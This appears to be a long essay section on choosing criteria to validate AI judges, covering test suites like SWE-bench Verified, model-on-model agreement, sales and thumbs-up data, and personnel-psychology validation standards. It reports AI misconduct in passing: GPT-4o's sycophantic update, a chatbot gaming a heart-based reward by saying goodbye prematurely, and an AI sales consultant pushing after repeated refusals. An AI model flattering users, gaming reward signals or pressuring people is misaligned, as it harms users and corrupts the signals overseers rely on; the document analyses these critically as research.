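Many experiments measure their final results with a criterion that a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The length and friendliness of the explanation that comes with the program don't affect the test result, so this kind of criterion avoids much of the contamination that affects human votes.

Landesberg and Narayan used tests as the criterion when GPT-4o-mini judged its own solutions to short programming problems. They first adjusted its scores to predict how often solutions passed. The adjusted scores for its own solutions were still 6.5 percentage points too high. If another model with the same preferences had supplied the criterion, they might never have detected this bias.

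But people write the tests, and the tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the project's code, and the change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

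OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, not a random sample. Bad tests are one reason models fail, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower among the rest. Even if all the rest were sound, the 82 flawed problems (59.4% of 138) would make up about 16% of the benchmark.

Such errors are systematic. A test that requires a particular function name will reject every correct solution that uses another name. A judge that favours solutions resembling the project's original code will therefore agree with the test more often than a judge that also accepts correct alternatives.

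OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the published solution can pass without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. This contaminates the criterion and can give one model an advantage unrelated to its skill. A judge that has seen the original solution may also pick answers that pass the tests because it recognises that solution, so its recovery rate would probably be higher on old problems than on new ones.

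A correct and secret test can still leave out much of what matters. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests in about 38% of cases, but METR judged that none of the passing code was ready for the projects to accept. The usual reasons were missing tests, poor formatting and generally weak code. In a 2026 comparison, maintainers of some of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed code that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

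Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect criterion. Maintainers may reject working code because it doesn't follow the project's conventions, and a human programmer would normally get comments and a chance to revise. The first comparison was small, with about seven passing attempts. But the gap in both comparisons is too large to dismiss, and passing the tests is a much lower standard than writing code that maintainers would accept.

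This is the same problem as with the expert who ignores whether a customer's fix will last. Suppose two pieces of code both pass the tests, but one is much easier to maintain. A judge that prefers the maintainable one scores no higher than a judge that picks at random. If that version has a small bug and the other doesn't, the judge scores lower for preferring it. A developer who wants code that people can build on could run the tests and also ask maintainers to review a few dozen of each judge's picks.

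### When another model decides

When no test exists, many researchers measure the result with another model's scores. These scores cost little and can be produced for any kind of answer, but the scoring model may make the same mistakes as the judge.

There is good evidence that they often do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. All four rated the same seven sets of items, which people had also rated, mostly on ordered scales. This table shows how closely the ratings agreed, measured by weighted kappa. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and larger differences between ratings lower it more.

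| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with the human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | .38 | .18 | .50 |
| Single replies in a dialogue | .57 | .39 | .36 |
| Whole dialogues | .61 | .35 | .29 |
| Assistants' replies | .66 | .31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | .70 | .46 | .39 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | .65 | .53 | .46 |
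| Replies in chats with a persona | .61 | .50 | .52 |

On all seven sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, averaging .60 among themselves and .39 with the labels. A researcher who used one of these judges as the criterion for another would therefore find much higher agreement than one who used the human labels.

Noisy human labels could produce the same pattern. On four of the sets, the judges agreed with the labels better than one rater agreed with the others, so those labels may be unreliable. Noise can't explain the essay results, however. A rough estimate treats kappa as a correlation and assumes that the judges' errors on the essays were independent. Judges that agree with one another at .38 would then each correlate √.38, or .62, with what they all measure. Because they agree with the labels at only .18, what they all measure could correlate with the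 labels at no more than .18/.62, or .29. Human raters agreed with one another at .50, so the judges seem to share something that the raters did not.

The error the judges share may only be strictness. On six of the seven sets, all four judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. Marking every essay one level down lowers the kappa but leaves the order of the essays unchanged. If that were the only difference, the judges would still be good at picking the best essay, but they would fail too many essays if the developer had set the pass mark using human ratings.

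The verdicts on individual items suggest that strictness doesn't fully explain the judges' agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human label. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% that independent errors would produce. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors. Some of the human labels in these cases may be wrong, but choosing a stronger model as the criterion doesn't guarantee an independent check.

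A model can still be a useful criterion for detecting errors it doesn't share. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted GPT-4.1-nano's scores to match GPT-5's on ordinary answers, then applied the same adjustment to the deliberately unhelpful ones. The adjusted scores were .31 higher than GPT-5's on a scale from 0 to 1, because GPT-5 detected a problem that GPT-4.1-nano missed. This kind of comparison can't reveal problems that both models miss.

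In the extreme case, the same judge picks the answers and measures the result. The recovery rate would be 100%, because a judge always picks the answer it scores highest. Researchers would not take that result seriously, but something similar can happen gradually across a field.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* (Dietz, 2026) describes how a judge can become a worse measure of systems that search for documents or answer questions from them. First, a study shows that the judge's ratings of existing systems agree with people's. Developers then build the judge into their systems, for instance to reorder search results, and human assessors confirm that this improves the results. But once most systems contain the judge, its scores partly measure how closely each system imitates it. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of an old keyword-search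 method, which would then earn a perfect score.

Using several judges, or a judge from another company, helps only for a while, because developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz therefore recommends that people assess the current systems afresh in every round of evaluation, arguing that human judgement is the one thing nobody can build into a system. This is true only of judgements people haven't made yet, since developers routinely train reward models on past ones. Ratings already used this way are no more independent than another model's scores.

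## Sales, user feedback and other outcomes of deployed systems

Companies that run AI systems record what their customers do, such as whether they pay, return the next week or like a reply. A developer can use these records as the criterion for validating an AI judge. The records are closer than an annotator's score to what the company wants, but they have the same faults that psychologists found in sales figures, as well as a few others.

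### A judge of sales conversations

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge's scores with payments on a large Chinese matchmaking platform. Parents register on behalf of their adult children, and a consultant chats with the parents and tries to sell them a membership, which costs from 469 yuan for a month to 1,688 yuan for a year. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the consultant's side of each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The criterion was whether the platform's records showed a completed payment.

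The main analysis covered 60 conversations with human consultants, 25 of which ended in payment.

| Dimension | Weight in the overall score | Rank correlation with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 20% | .368 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to wait) | 20% | .354 |
| Empathy | 20% | .178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 10% | .156 |
| Handling objections | 15% | .143 |
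| Consistency with the brand | 5% | .138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | .018 |
| Overall score | – | .272 |

Only the first two dimensions remained significant after a correction for testing seven at once. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that weak dimensions such as memory dilute the overall score, so it predicts payment less well than the best dimensions do.

They acknowledge that they did not test the difference between the correlations of .368 for finding out needs and .272 for the overall score. With 60 conversations, the 95% confidence intervals run from about .13 to .57 and from about .02 to .49, respectively. A proper test would also need the correlation between the two scores, because they come from the same conversations. Even if that correlation were .90, the p-value would be about .08. Finding out needs also had the highest of seven correlations, so chance probably inflated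 it. In an earlier pilot its correlation was only .146.

The near-zero correlation between Claude's memory scores and payment is also open to more than one reading. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute it to memory being irrelevant to sales, not to Claude measuring memory badly. But a very unreliable memory score would produce the same result, and they had no human ratings to compare with Claude's.

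They then gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, which raised the overall correlation to .351. When they fitted weights on three quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, the average correlation was .294, compared with .179 for equal weights. Each test set had only 15 conversations, and the results varied widely.

A judge that predicts payment better is an improvement only if payment is the right goal for the platform. A consultant who misstates the terms may sell as many memberships as an honest one, so accuracy's low correlation with payment does not make accuracy less important. The revised weights count accuracy slightly more than before.

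### A pilot that pointed the wrong way

The pilot had suggested that the judge gave lower scores to conversations that led to a sale. Of its 14 conversations, the three that led to a sale averaged 2.48, and the other 11 averaged 2.70. If this had been true in general, the platform would have done better by choosing consultants with low scores.

But the pilot mixed four conversations by human consultants with ten by an AI consultant, and humans made all three sales, so comparing sold with unsold conversations mostly meant comparing the human consultants with the AI. The researchers had also favoured successful conversations when choosing the human ones, and had chosen the AI ones for high engagement. The AI consultant remembered details well but paced its selling badly. In six of its ten conversations, it kept pushing after the customer had refused at least three times.

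Among the 60 human conversations, those that led to a sale had an average score of 2.82, compared with 2.46 for the rest. The pilot was too small to reveal the problem by itself. Its only unsuccessful human conversation scored higher than all three sales, so leaving out the AI consultant's conversations would not have reversed the pilot's result.

### What a payment reflects

The larger study also has selection problems. The researchers drew the paid conversations from a pool of 170 "golden" ones and required at least five messages from the customer. For the unpaid conversations, they required at least eight and spread the sample across consultants. The two groups could therefore differ in length and in which consultants did the selling. Length doesn't seem to explain the results, since a one-point rise in pacing went with 2.71 times the odds of payment before adjusting for the number of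 messages and 3.18 times after. The study did not control for the consultants' experience.

The sample also overrepresents payment, which followed 42% of its conversations but only about 0.5% of those on the whole platform (319 of 59,316). Researchers have to oversample rare cases to study them, but doing so raises the correlation. If paid and unpaid conversations differ as much across the platform as they do in the sample, the overall score would correlate only about .04 with payment there. Given one paid and one unpaid conversation, the judge would still score the paid one higher about 65% of the time, as in the sample. The .272 is therefore not comparable with a coefficient from a setting where success is more or less common.

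A more serious problem is that customers differ in how much they want to buy before the conversation starts. A parent who has already decided to pay will answer questions readily and rarely object, which makes the consultant seem well paced and good at finding out needs. The parent's earlier decision also leads to a payment. This is the same opportunity bias as with the salesperson's rich territory, except that prior intent improves both the predictor and the criterion. Chen, Liu and colleagues discuss this risk but have no measure of prior intent.

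The judge had even more direct evidence of the outcome, because it read the entire transcript, including the customer's replies. It probably saw many of the sales close. The researchers found complaints about the purchase in some of the platform's transcripts, so those transcripts continue after the payment. A judge that sees the customer buy may rate the consultant's earlier moves more favorably. Seeing the criterion would inflate the validity coefficient in the same way as in SIOP's example of contamination, where the supervisor knew the employee's test score.

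To keep the judge from seeing the outcome, Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest scoring only the early part of each conversation and checking whether those scores predict a later payment. Other judges would need the same precaution. In *SkillForge* (2026), which concerns technical support for cloud computing, the judge receives a summary of the customer's case that includes its final resolution. Knowing the resolution may help the judge decide whether a reply was acceptable, but its scores would then be little evidence that a judge can predict which cases get resolved.

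Payment also doesn't measure whether the customer benefited, so using it as the criterion gives credit for any pressure that produces a sale. Half of the successful conversations examined in the matchmaking study showed a loss of trust after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. Some customers were elderly parents who bought on impulse late at night. The human consultants all created urgency by suggesting that the offer was scarce, and the judge's pacing score penalised this only when the consultant also overrode a refusal.

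The platform later revised its AI consultant, whose average pacing score rose from 1.60 in the pilot to 2.70. Nobody has shown that sales also rose. If cooperative customers produced the high pacing scores, a consultant with better pacing might sell no more than before.

### Randomised tests of web pages

An A/B test controls for visitors' prior intent. A company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and counts how many in each group buy or sign up. Because assignment is random, visitors who already intended to do so should be about equally common in both groups.

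In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, predict the winners of 330 A/B tests from screenshots of the two pages in each test. The judge voted 16 to 20 times per test. The tests came from the case library of an agency that helps companies increase their sales. The pages were not AI outputs, but the method would be the same if they were. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions, and declares this conflict of interest in the paper.

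The changed page won 76% of the decisive tests in the library, so a judge that always picked the new version would be right on 76% of them. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Across all the tests, the judge did slightly better than chance (kappa = .141, 95% CI .034 to .248). On the 150 tests with a statistically significant result, where the winners were most certain, it may have done no better than chance (kappa = .108, 95% CI −.049 to .264).

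Dooskin also recalculated the results from the number of visitors and sales in each test, and found that 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without statistically significant results. Many of those labels are presumably wrong, and random errors should have lowered the judge's agreement with them. Instead, the judge seemed to agree with them more than with the labels from significant tests. Dooskin's explanation is that the agency and the model share assumptions about what makes a good page, so they agree on doubtful cases whether or not those assumptions are true. This would be contamination related to the predictor, which is the most misleading kind.

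The evidence for this reading is weak. The two intervals overlap almost completely, and the 330 tests include the 150 significant ones. The original page also won 30% of the non-significant tests but only 20% of the significant ones, and kappa tends to be lower when one answer dominates, even if the judge is equally skilled. It is also unclear how the agency's assumptions would affect the labels, since Dooskin describes the non-significant winners as the versions that happened to be ahead in the count. The agency could still have influenced the library by choosing which tests to include.

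Better evidence comes from 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing. Each predicted the winners of 50 tests with significant results, half won by the original page and half by the new one. They were right 48.5% of the time, with a kappa of −.03. The interval for kappa is wide, from −.24 to .17, so they may have had a little skill. They agreed with one another much more than with the test results, at .53. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, and Dooskin estimates that the 15 votes carried about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

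If a developer had validated a judge of web pages against the average judgment of these 15 experts, the criterion would have been very reliable but almost useless for predicting sales. *SkillForge* describes its judge as a proxy for business measures such as user satisfaction, and as evidence reports over 90% agreement between the judge and the consensus of two experts. A support expert can often tell whether advice is correct, which is easier than predicting what strangers will buy, but the agreement does not show that customers were satisfied.

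Squoosh markets the judge as useful when its votes are lopsided. When it answered only if one page led by at least 60% of the votes, it covered 49% of the tests, and kappa on the significant ones rose to .311 (interval .025 to .555). Dooskin tried four cut-offs, including this one, after seeing the results. In a further check on held-out tests, the judge was unanimous on 33, and kappa on those was −.10. It was right on 75.8% of the 33, while always picking the new page would have been right on 93.9%.

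On the 31 tests where both this run and an earlier one were unanimous, the two runs gave the same answer every time, so the judge was consistent even though it had no measurable skill. The sample was too small to rule out the commercial claim, and Squoosh deserves some credit for publishing a result unfavorable to itself.

### A judge trained to predict hearts

Sales are one kind of user response, and reacting with a button is another that takes much less effort. In Meta's AI chatbot, a user can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart.

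To validate the reward model, they averaged its scores for each of ten versions of the chatbot, all answering the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated .95 with the rate of hearts each version received from real users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .80 to .99, but even .80 would be a very high validity coefficient.

Hearts are a weak criterion because they cover little of what makes a chatbot useful. Users give them to only about 0.1% of replies, mostly for an encouraging tone or a friendly end to a conversation. The reward model predicts hearts with high validity, but it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, it would overweight "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone".

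They also trained the chatbot to earn hearts, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared the results on randomly assigned users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which learned from expert annotators, so it is only a second imperfect criterion. The goodbyes are easier to interpret. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in several consecutive replies to a user who hadn't finished. It also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. This version still scored best in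 the live test, which measured hearts.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with whether users come back. The odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of their first-day replies that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, after allowing for some differences in use. For a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who already like the chatbot probably give hearts and return, so the relationship may not be causal.

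Even if the link between hearts and retention were causal, the effect in the experiment would be tiny. The 28% increase took hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, or 0.028 percentage points. If the link held for so small a change, it would raise the odds of a user returning by about 0.02%. The link with retention is therefore weak support for using hearts as a training goal.

### Thumbs-up data and the flattery of GPT-4o

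In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of how this happened. The company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' votes can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed.

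In the psychologists' terms, flattery contaminated the votes, because users may reward a reply that pleases them even if it is no more useful. The votes were also deficient, since they could miss later outcomes. A user praised for a bad business plan can vote at once but may not lose money on it until months later. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly admits that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

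OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs-up votes, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. Flattery could improve all of these, so the test had the same flaw as the training signal. Random assignment would have made users with and without the update comparable, but it would not have made their votes a better measure of benefit.

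Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. These experts did better than the ones who predicted A/B tests, possibly because they were judging behaviour they could see for themselves rather than guessing how thousands of shoppers would react to a page.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that GPT-4o was not an isolated case. It examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Claude Opus 4.5 identified those in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

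The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice or moral judgement and seemed to regret it. So the votes reflected some of the harm that users noticed, but apparently not harm that they missed. Regret counted only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so the comparison leaves out anyone who regretted a message the next day and never returned.

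The study shows that a high share of thumbs-up is poor evidence that a conversation did users good. It doesn't prove that users prefer harmful replies, because people choose whether to vote, their votes cover whole conversations, and the study could not show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

### Waiting for a later outcome

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that goes wrong within a few weeks, but it may not help with flattery, because a flattered user can stay satisfied for a long time. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had acted on a false belief kept believing it.

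Developers can measure users' behaviour instead of asking for their opinion, but they then have to decide what the behaviour means. *SkillChain* (2026), which describes an AI shopping assistant, measures how long people stay on a reply, whether they scroll to the end and whether they return within a week. Someone may stay because the reply is interesting or because it is confusing. A return visit is presumably a good sign for a shopping assistant, but a bad one for a support desk if the customer has the same complaint. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) combines satisfaction surveys with measures of whether the agent completed the task, so developers can at least notice when customers are happy with an agent that didn't help them.

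Later outcomes are also hard to connect to a judge's individual scores. If users give hearts to 0.1% of replies, a sample of 10,000 scored replies will contain about ten hearts. A user who cancels a subscription in March may have read hundreds of replies since January, and nobody knows which of them influenced the decision. Field outcomes are therefore usually better for checking whether a judge ranks whole systems correctly than whether it can pick the best of four answers. Han and colleagues predicted other quick reactions with some success, but caution that retention is much harder to predict.

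Field outcomes can reveal mistakes that experts share, as the A/B tests did, and random assignment can show that a change in the system caused a change in sales. Neither can show that a sale was good for the buyer. The matchmaking platform could get better evidence by randomly assigning parents to several versions of its AI consultant. The judge would score only the messages sent before anyone mentions a price, and the criterion would be payments that customers had not reversed three months later. These steps would balance parents' prior intent to buy across the versions, hide the sale from the judge and exclude most refunds. The platform would still have to ask the families whether the service had helped anyone find a partner.

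## How the personnel tradition chooses criteria, applied to judges

Every downstream measure has flaws, so a developer validating an AI judge has to choose among imperfect criteria. Personnel psychologists face the same choice with measures of job performance. They advise deciding what success in the job includes before looking at the available data. They then recommend listing the measures that could stand for success, comparing them, and keeping the chosen ones independent of the predictor. Many researchers have instead used whichever criterion was easiest to get, and Gottfredson notes that critics have often faulted them for it.

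### Starting with the job

A *job analysis* is a systematic study of what a job involves. Analysts usually list the tasks, and people who know the job rate how critical and frequent each one is. Researchers then use these ratings to choose the tasks the criterion will cover. The analysis comes first because people tend to let the data they already have shape their idea of success. A company that starts from its thumbs-up votes may soon equate popular answers with good ones.

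With an AI judge, the job to analyse is that of the system whose outputs it scores. The company with the customer-support assistant might start by stating that the assistant exists to solve customers' problems in a way that lasts. It would then have to settle some less obvious questions, several of which are on Gottfredson's list and apply almost unchanged. One is whether to measure what workers can do at their best or what they usually do. Test questions written by experts show the assistant's ability, while logs of real chats show its everyday performance, including with customers who describe their problem badly. Another is whether success means a high average, consistent work, or little work below an acceptable limit. An assistant with a slightly lower average may be better if it never tells a customer to open a live power supply.

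Lists of tasks can leave out important parts of a job. Workers juggle tasks, interrupt them and cope with colleagues' mistakes, and Gottfredson points out that testing each task in isolation misses this. Analysts also sometimes exclude rare tasks before assessing how critical they are, which probably biases the sample towards routine work.

A criterion built from the company's fifty most common questions would have both faults. It might consist largely of password resets and billing queries, and omit customers who have had an account stolen or received wrong advice in an earlier chat. The company could include extra cases like these, as long as it reports them separately or weights them by their real frequency in the overall figures.

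### What a criterion measures and why it matters

Gottfredson separates what a criterion actually measures, which she calls its construct validity, from its relevance, which is whether that kind of performance serves the organisation's goals. An employer can get some idea of a hiring test's value without knowing which ability it measures, by checking whether it predicts job performance. Researchers seldom have a further measure for a criterion to predict, so they have to understand what the criterion measures and then argue that it matters.

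The argument should include the intermediate steps. Gottfredson's examples include a worker whose errors leave equipment idle and one whose erratic work needs more supervision. In the support company, wrong advice about a refund might force a human agent to reverse a decision while other customers wait. If the company can't describe any such effect of a friendly answer, it has little reason to count friendliness as success.

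This exercise can also reveal side effects. Suppose the assistant closes easy tickets quickly but passes the hard ones to human agents with muddled summaries. A criterion that covers only the assistant's own chats would not count the extra work this creates for the agents.

Binning and Barrett (1989), in *Validity of Personnel Decisions*, set out the separate inferences behind a claim that a test is valid. Here they are for a judge that should recognise accurate answers and that the company checks against votes:

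| Inference | Question for the company | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the judge's scores to the votes | Do answers with higher scores get more thumbs-up? | The validity coefficient |
| From the votes to success | Do thumbs-up go to answers that solved the problem? | Follow-up calls to customers |
| From the judge's scores to accuracy | Do the scores reflect accuracy, or something like length? | Pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy or only in length |
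| From accuracy to success | Do accurate answers solve customers' problems? | Case records, or experiments with different answers |
| From the judge's scores to success | Do answers with higher scores solve more problems? | No complete direct test |

The company wants the answer in the last row. Sackett, Putka and McCloy use the term "predictive inference" in *The Concept of Validity and the Process of Validation* for the step from test scores to future job behaviour or another criterion of interest. The company can support this step through the votes or through accuracy, and should preferably do both, because neither argument is conclusive. If the judge's scores correlate .50 with the votes, and the votes correlate .50 with success, the correlation between scores and success could still lie anywhere from −.50 to 1.

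### Comparing the candidates

The company's candidate criteria might be customer votes, experts' ratings, reopened tickets and a second model's scores. Gottfredson compares criteria on validity, reliability, cost, acceptability to the people involved, and how easily the measure deteriorates with use. Relevance, deficiency and contamination come under validity, which she considers the most important. Cost and acceptability determine whether a criterion is practical.

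Deterioration is easy to overlook because a criterion may work well in a study and then fail once people have a stake in it. Gottfredson cites Bartlett's finding that scores on the same performance measure were sometimes uncorrelated when collected once for research and once for staff appraisal. Votes may also deteriorate as a criterion when a company starts training on them, as with the chatbot that learned to say goodbye.

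The company can test whether two criteria measure the same thing by correlating them and correcting for random error in both. Suppose votes and expert ratings correlate .30, with reliabilities of .50 and .60. The corrected correlation is .30/√(.50 × .60), or about .55. Under Gottfredson's procedure, two measures count as equivalent only if this figure exceeds .90, so votes and expert ratings are not interchangeable here. Even .90 is a fairly loose standard, because if two criteria correlate .90, a judge that correlates .60 with one could correlate anywhere from .19 to .89 with the other.

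The correlation also doesn't show why two criteria agree, and they may agree because they share a contaminant. Gottfredson therefore recommends correlating each criterion with a varied set of other measures. For the support company, these could include the length and friendliness of an answer, the type of problem, and the number of statements that match the product manual. If votes correlate mainly with friendliness and expert ratings mainly with matches to the manual, that suggests the two criteria measure different things.

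This comparison also helps to test whether a cheap criterion can replace an expensive one when both lead to the same decisions about applicants. Gottfredson sees merit in the argument for replacing it, but objects that the agreement may only reflect a narrow set of predictors. Suppose one criterion depends equally on accuracy and durability, another depends equally on accuracy and friendliness, and these three qualities are independent. The two criteria then correlate only .50. If the company's judges differ only in how well they detect accuracy, both criteria will rank them in the same order and seem interchangeable. But a new judge that rewards friendliness will do much better on the second criterion than on the first.

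Gottfredson also warns against treating one measure as the benchmark and keeping whichever cheaper substitute agrees with it best. Two substitutes can agree equally well with the benchmark but have different faults. If the benchmark is flawed, the best substitute may not be the one that agrees with it best. Researchers studying AI judges take this risk when they accept human ratings as the benchmark without checking them.

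A small study can easily mislead the company at this stage. In Schmidt and Hunter's analyses of mental ability tests, statistical artefacts accounted for 75% of the variance in validity coefficients between studies. Sampling error, the chance differences between samples, made up 85% of that share, or about 64% of the total variance.

The company could also develop better measures than the ones it has. In Gottfredson's procedure, researchers who find a serious fault in a criterion go back and improve it. Similarly, the company could replace a general thumbs-up with the question "Is your problem solved?", which might reduce the influence of friendliness on the answer.

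### Keeping the criterion independent of the judge

An expert who sees the judge's score beside the answer is like the supervisor in SIOP's example who knows an employee's test score. The company should hide the score, any explanation from the judge, and the name of the system that wrote the answer. It should also ask experts not to draft their ratings with a language model, because the criterion would then depend partly on another AI judge.

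The judge's scores can also affect a criterion that involves no rating. Suppose the company already uses the judge, and a human agent follows up on every answer with a low score. Without the follow-up, customers would reopen 30% of the tickets with low scores and 10% of those with high scores. The follow-up cuts the 30% to 5%. In the records, tickets with low scores are now reopened less often than those with high scores, so a useful judge appears to give worse answers higher scores.

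To avoid this, the company can run the judge without acting on its scores, much as the Army Air Force trained pilots regardless of their scores. It could also skip follow-up on a random share of low-scoring answers, except where the advice might be dangerous.

Predictor and criterion should come from separate sources where possible. The study of depression interviews found much higher correlations when both came from the same interview. A judge that reads only the chat can be checked against account records or a later phone call. If the company has to use something the customer wrote in the chat, it should at least cut the transcript before that point, so the judge can't read the final "thanks, that worked".

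Some contamination will remain, and the company can measure what it suspects. Suppose a judge's scores correlate .45 with votes, and friendliness correlates .40 with the votes and .50 with the scores. Removing the effect of friendliness from the votes gives a validity of:

(.45 − .40 × .50)/√(1 − .40²) = .27

The company should report both .45 and .27. As with answer length, the adjusted figure is the better estimate only if friendliness does not help customers solve their problems.

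### One criterion or several

In *A Note on the Criterion* (1963), Marvin Dunnette urged psychologists to give up looking for a single measure of job success. He thought success had many dimensions, which researchers should study separately. But an employer either hires an applicant or doesn't, and needs some overall judgement to decide.

Schmidt and Kaplan (1971), in *Composite vs. Multiple Criteria*, argued that advocates of composite criteria and advocates of multiple criteria had different purposes. An employer choosing between tests wants to know how much the people selected with each test will be worth to the organisation. The employer therefore needs a *composite criterion*, which combines the dimensions with weights that reflect their value. A researcher who wants to understand why a test works needs to keep the dimensions separate. Researchers can do both analyses with the same data.

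The weights may also depend on the decision. In the textbook chapter *The Criterion Domain*, Brown gives one set of weights for promoting an employee to supervisor and another for dismissing one. He also describes a composite for an administrative assistant that weights oral communication, procedural knowledge and dealing with clients at 30% each and typing speed at 10%, so someone who couldn't type at all could still score 90 out of 100.

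A weighted average always allows this kind of compensation, which would be unacceptable if an AI assistant had disclosed a customer's address. The support company could set a minimum standard for such failures and average only the rest. It could then use the composite to choose a judge and the separate results to find out what that judge misses.

The overall score in the study of matchmaking consultants combined seven of the judge's own scores, so it was a composite of predictors rather than a composite criterion. A developer may choose the weights in a composite of predictors by testing which ones best predict the criterion on new data. The weights in a composite criterion have to come from what the company values. If the company adjusted these weights to raise the correlation with its judge, it would give less weight to whatever the judge fails to detect.

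### Criteria and time

Thorndike, who introduced the term *ultimate criterion*, also distinguished *immediate* criteria, which are available early, from *intermediate* ones, which come later and are usually closer to the final goal. For a wartime pilot, the immediate criterion might be passing flight training, and the intermediate one performing well in a squadron. For the support assistant, a thumbs-up is immediate, a ticket that stays closed for 30 days is intermediate, and a problem that stays solved is the ultimate criterion.

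A later criterion isn't always better, because more unrelated events can influence it. For example, a customer may reopen a ticket on day 29 because the cable has since been damaged.

Psychologists have also disputed whether criteria change over time. In 1956 Edwin Ghiselli argued that the dimensions of success in a job can shift as workers gain experience, so a test might predict performance in the early months but not later. Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985), in *The Concept of Dynamic Criteria*, objected that psychologists were using the phrase "dynamic criteria" for changes in average performance, in how workers ranked, and in a test's validity. They found little evidence that any of these was a general problem and attributed much of the apparent change to faults in the studies.

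Unreliable measurement is one such fault. If every worker's true performance stays the same but each year's measure has a reliability of .50, scores from two years will correlate only .50. In 1989, Austin, Humphreys and Hulin disputed Barrett and colleagues' reading of the evidence.

These kinds of change affect a judge differently. If a better router halves the number of reopened tickets for every assistant, the average changes, but the judge may rank the assistants as well as before. If the company launches a product whose faults the judge can't recognise, the judge's validity will fall. The company should therefore repeat the validation when its products, customers or policies change. If the validity coefficient falls, the company should check whether the criterion has become less reliable before concluding that the judge has become worse.

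### What professional standards require

Two American documents turn much of this advice into standards for employers. The American Psychological Association's council has approved one of them, SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), as authoritative guidance on employee selection testing. The *Principles* advise researchers to choose criteria for their relevance, reliability and freedom from contamination, not their availability.

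The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the U.S. Department of Labor's *Technical standards for validity studies* (1978), set minimum requirements for validity studies. Under the 1978 text, employers had to keep test scores out of any judgement of employees used as a criterion. Criteria had to represent important work behaviour or outcomes. Employers could use production rates, error rates or absences without a full job analysis, but only if they showed that these mattered in their workplace. An employer that used success in training had to show that the training was relevant to the job. By the same reasoning, a developer that uses public benchmark scores as its criterion should show that the benchmark resembles the work its system will do.

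The Guidelines concern fairness in hiring and do not cover judges of chatbot answers. Even for hiring tests, they require no validity study when a procedure has no adverse impact, which means roughly that no racial, ethnic or sex group has a substantially lower selection rate (eCFR, the online federal regulations).

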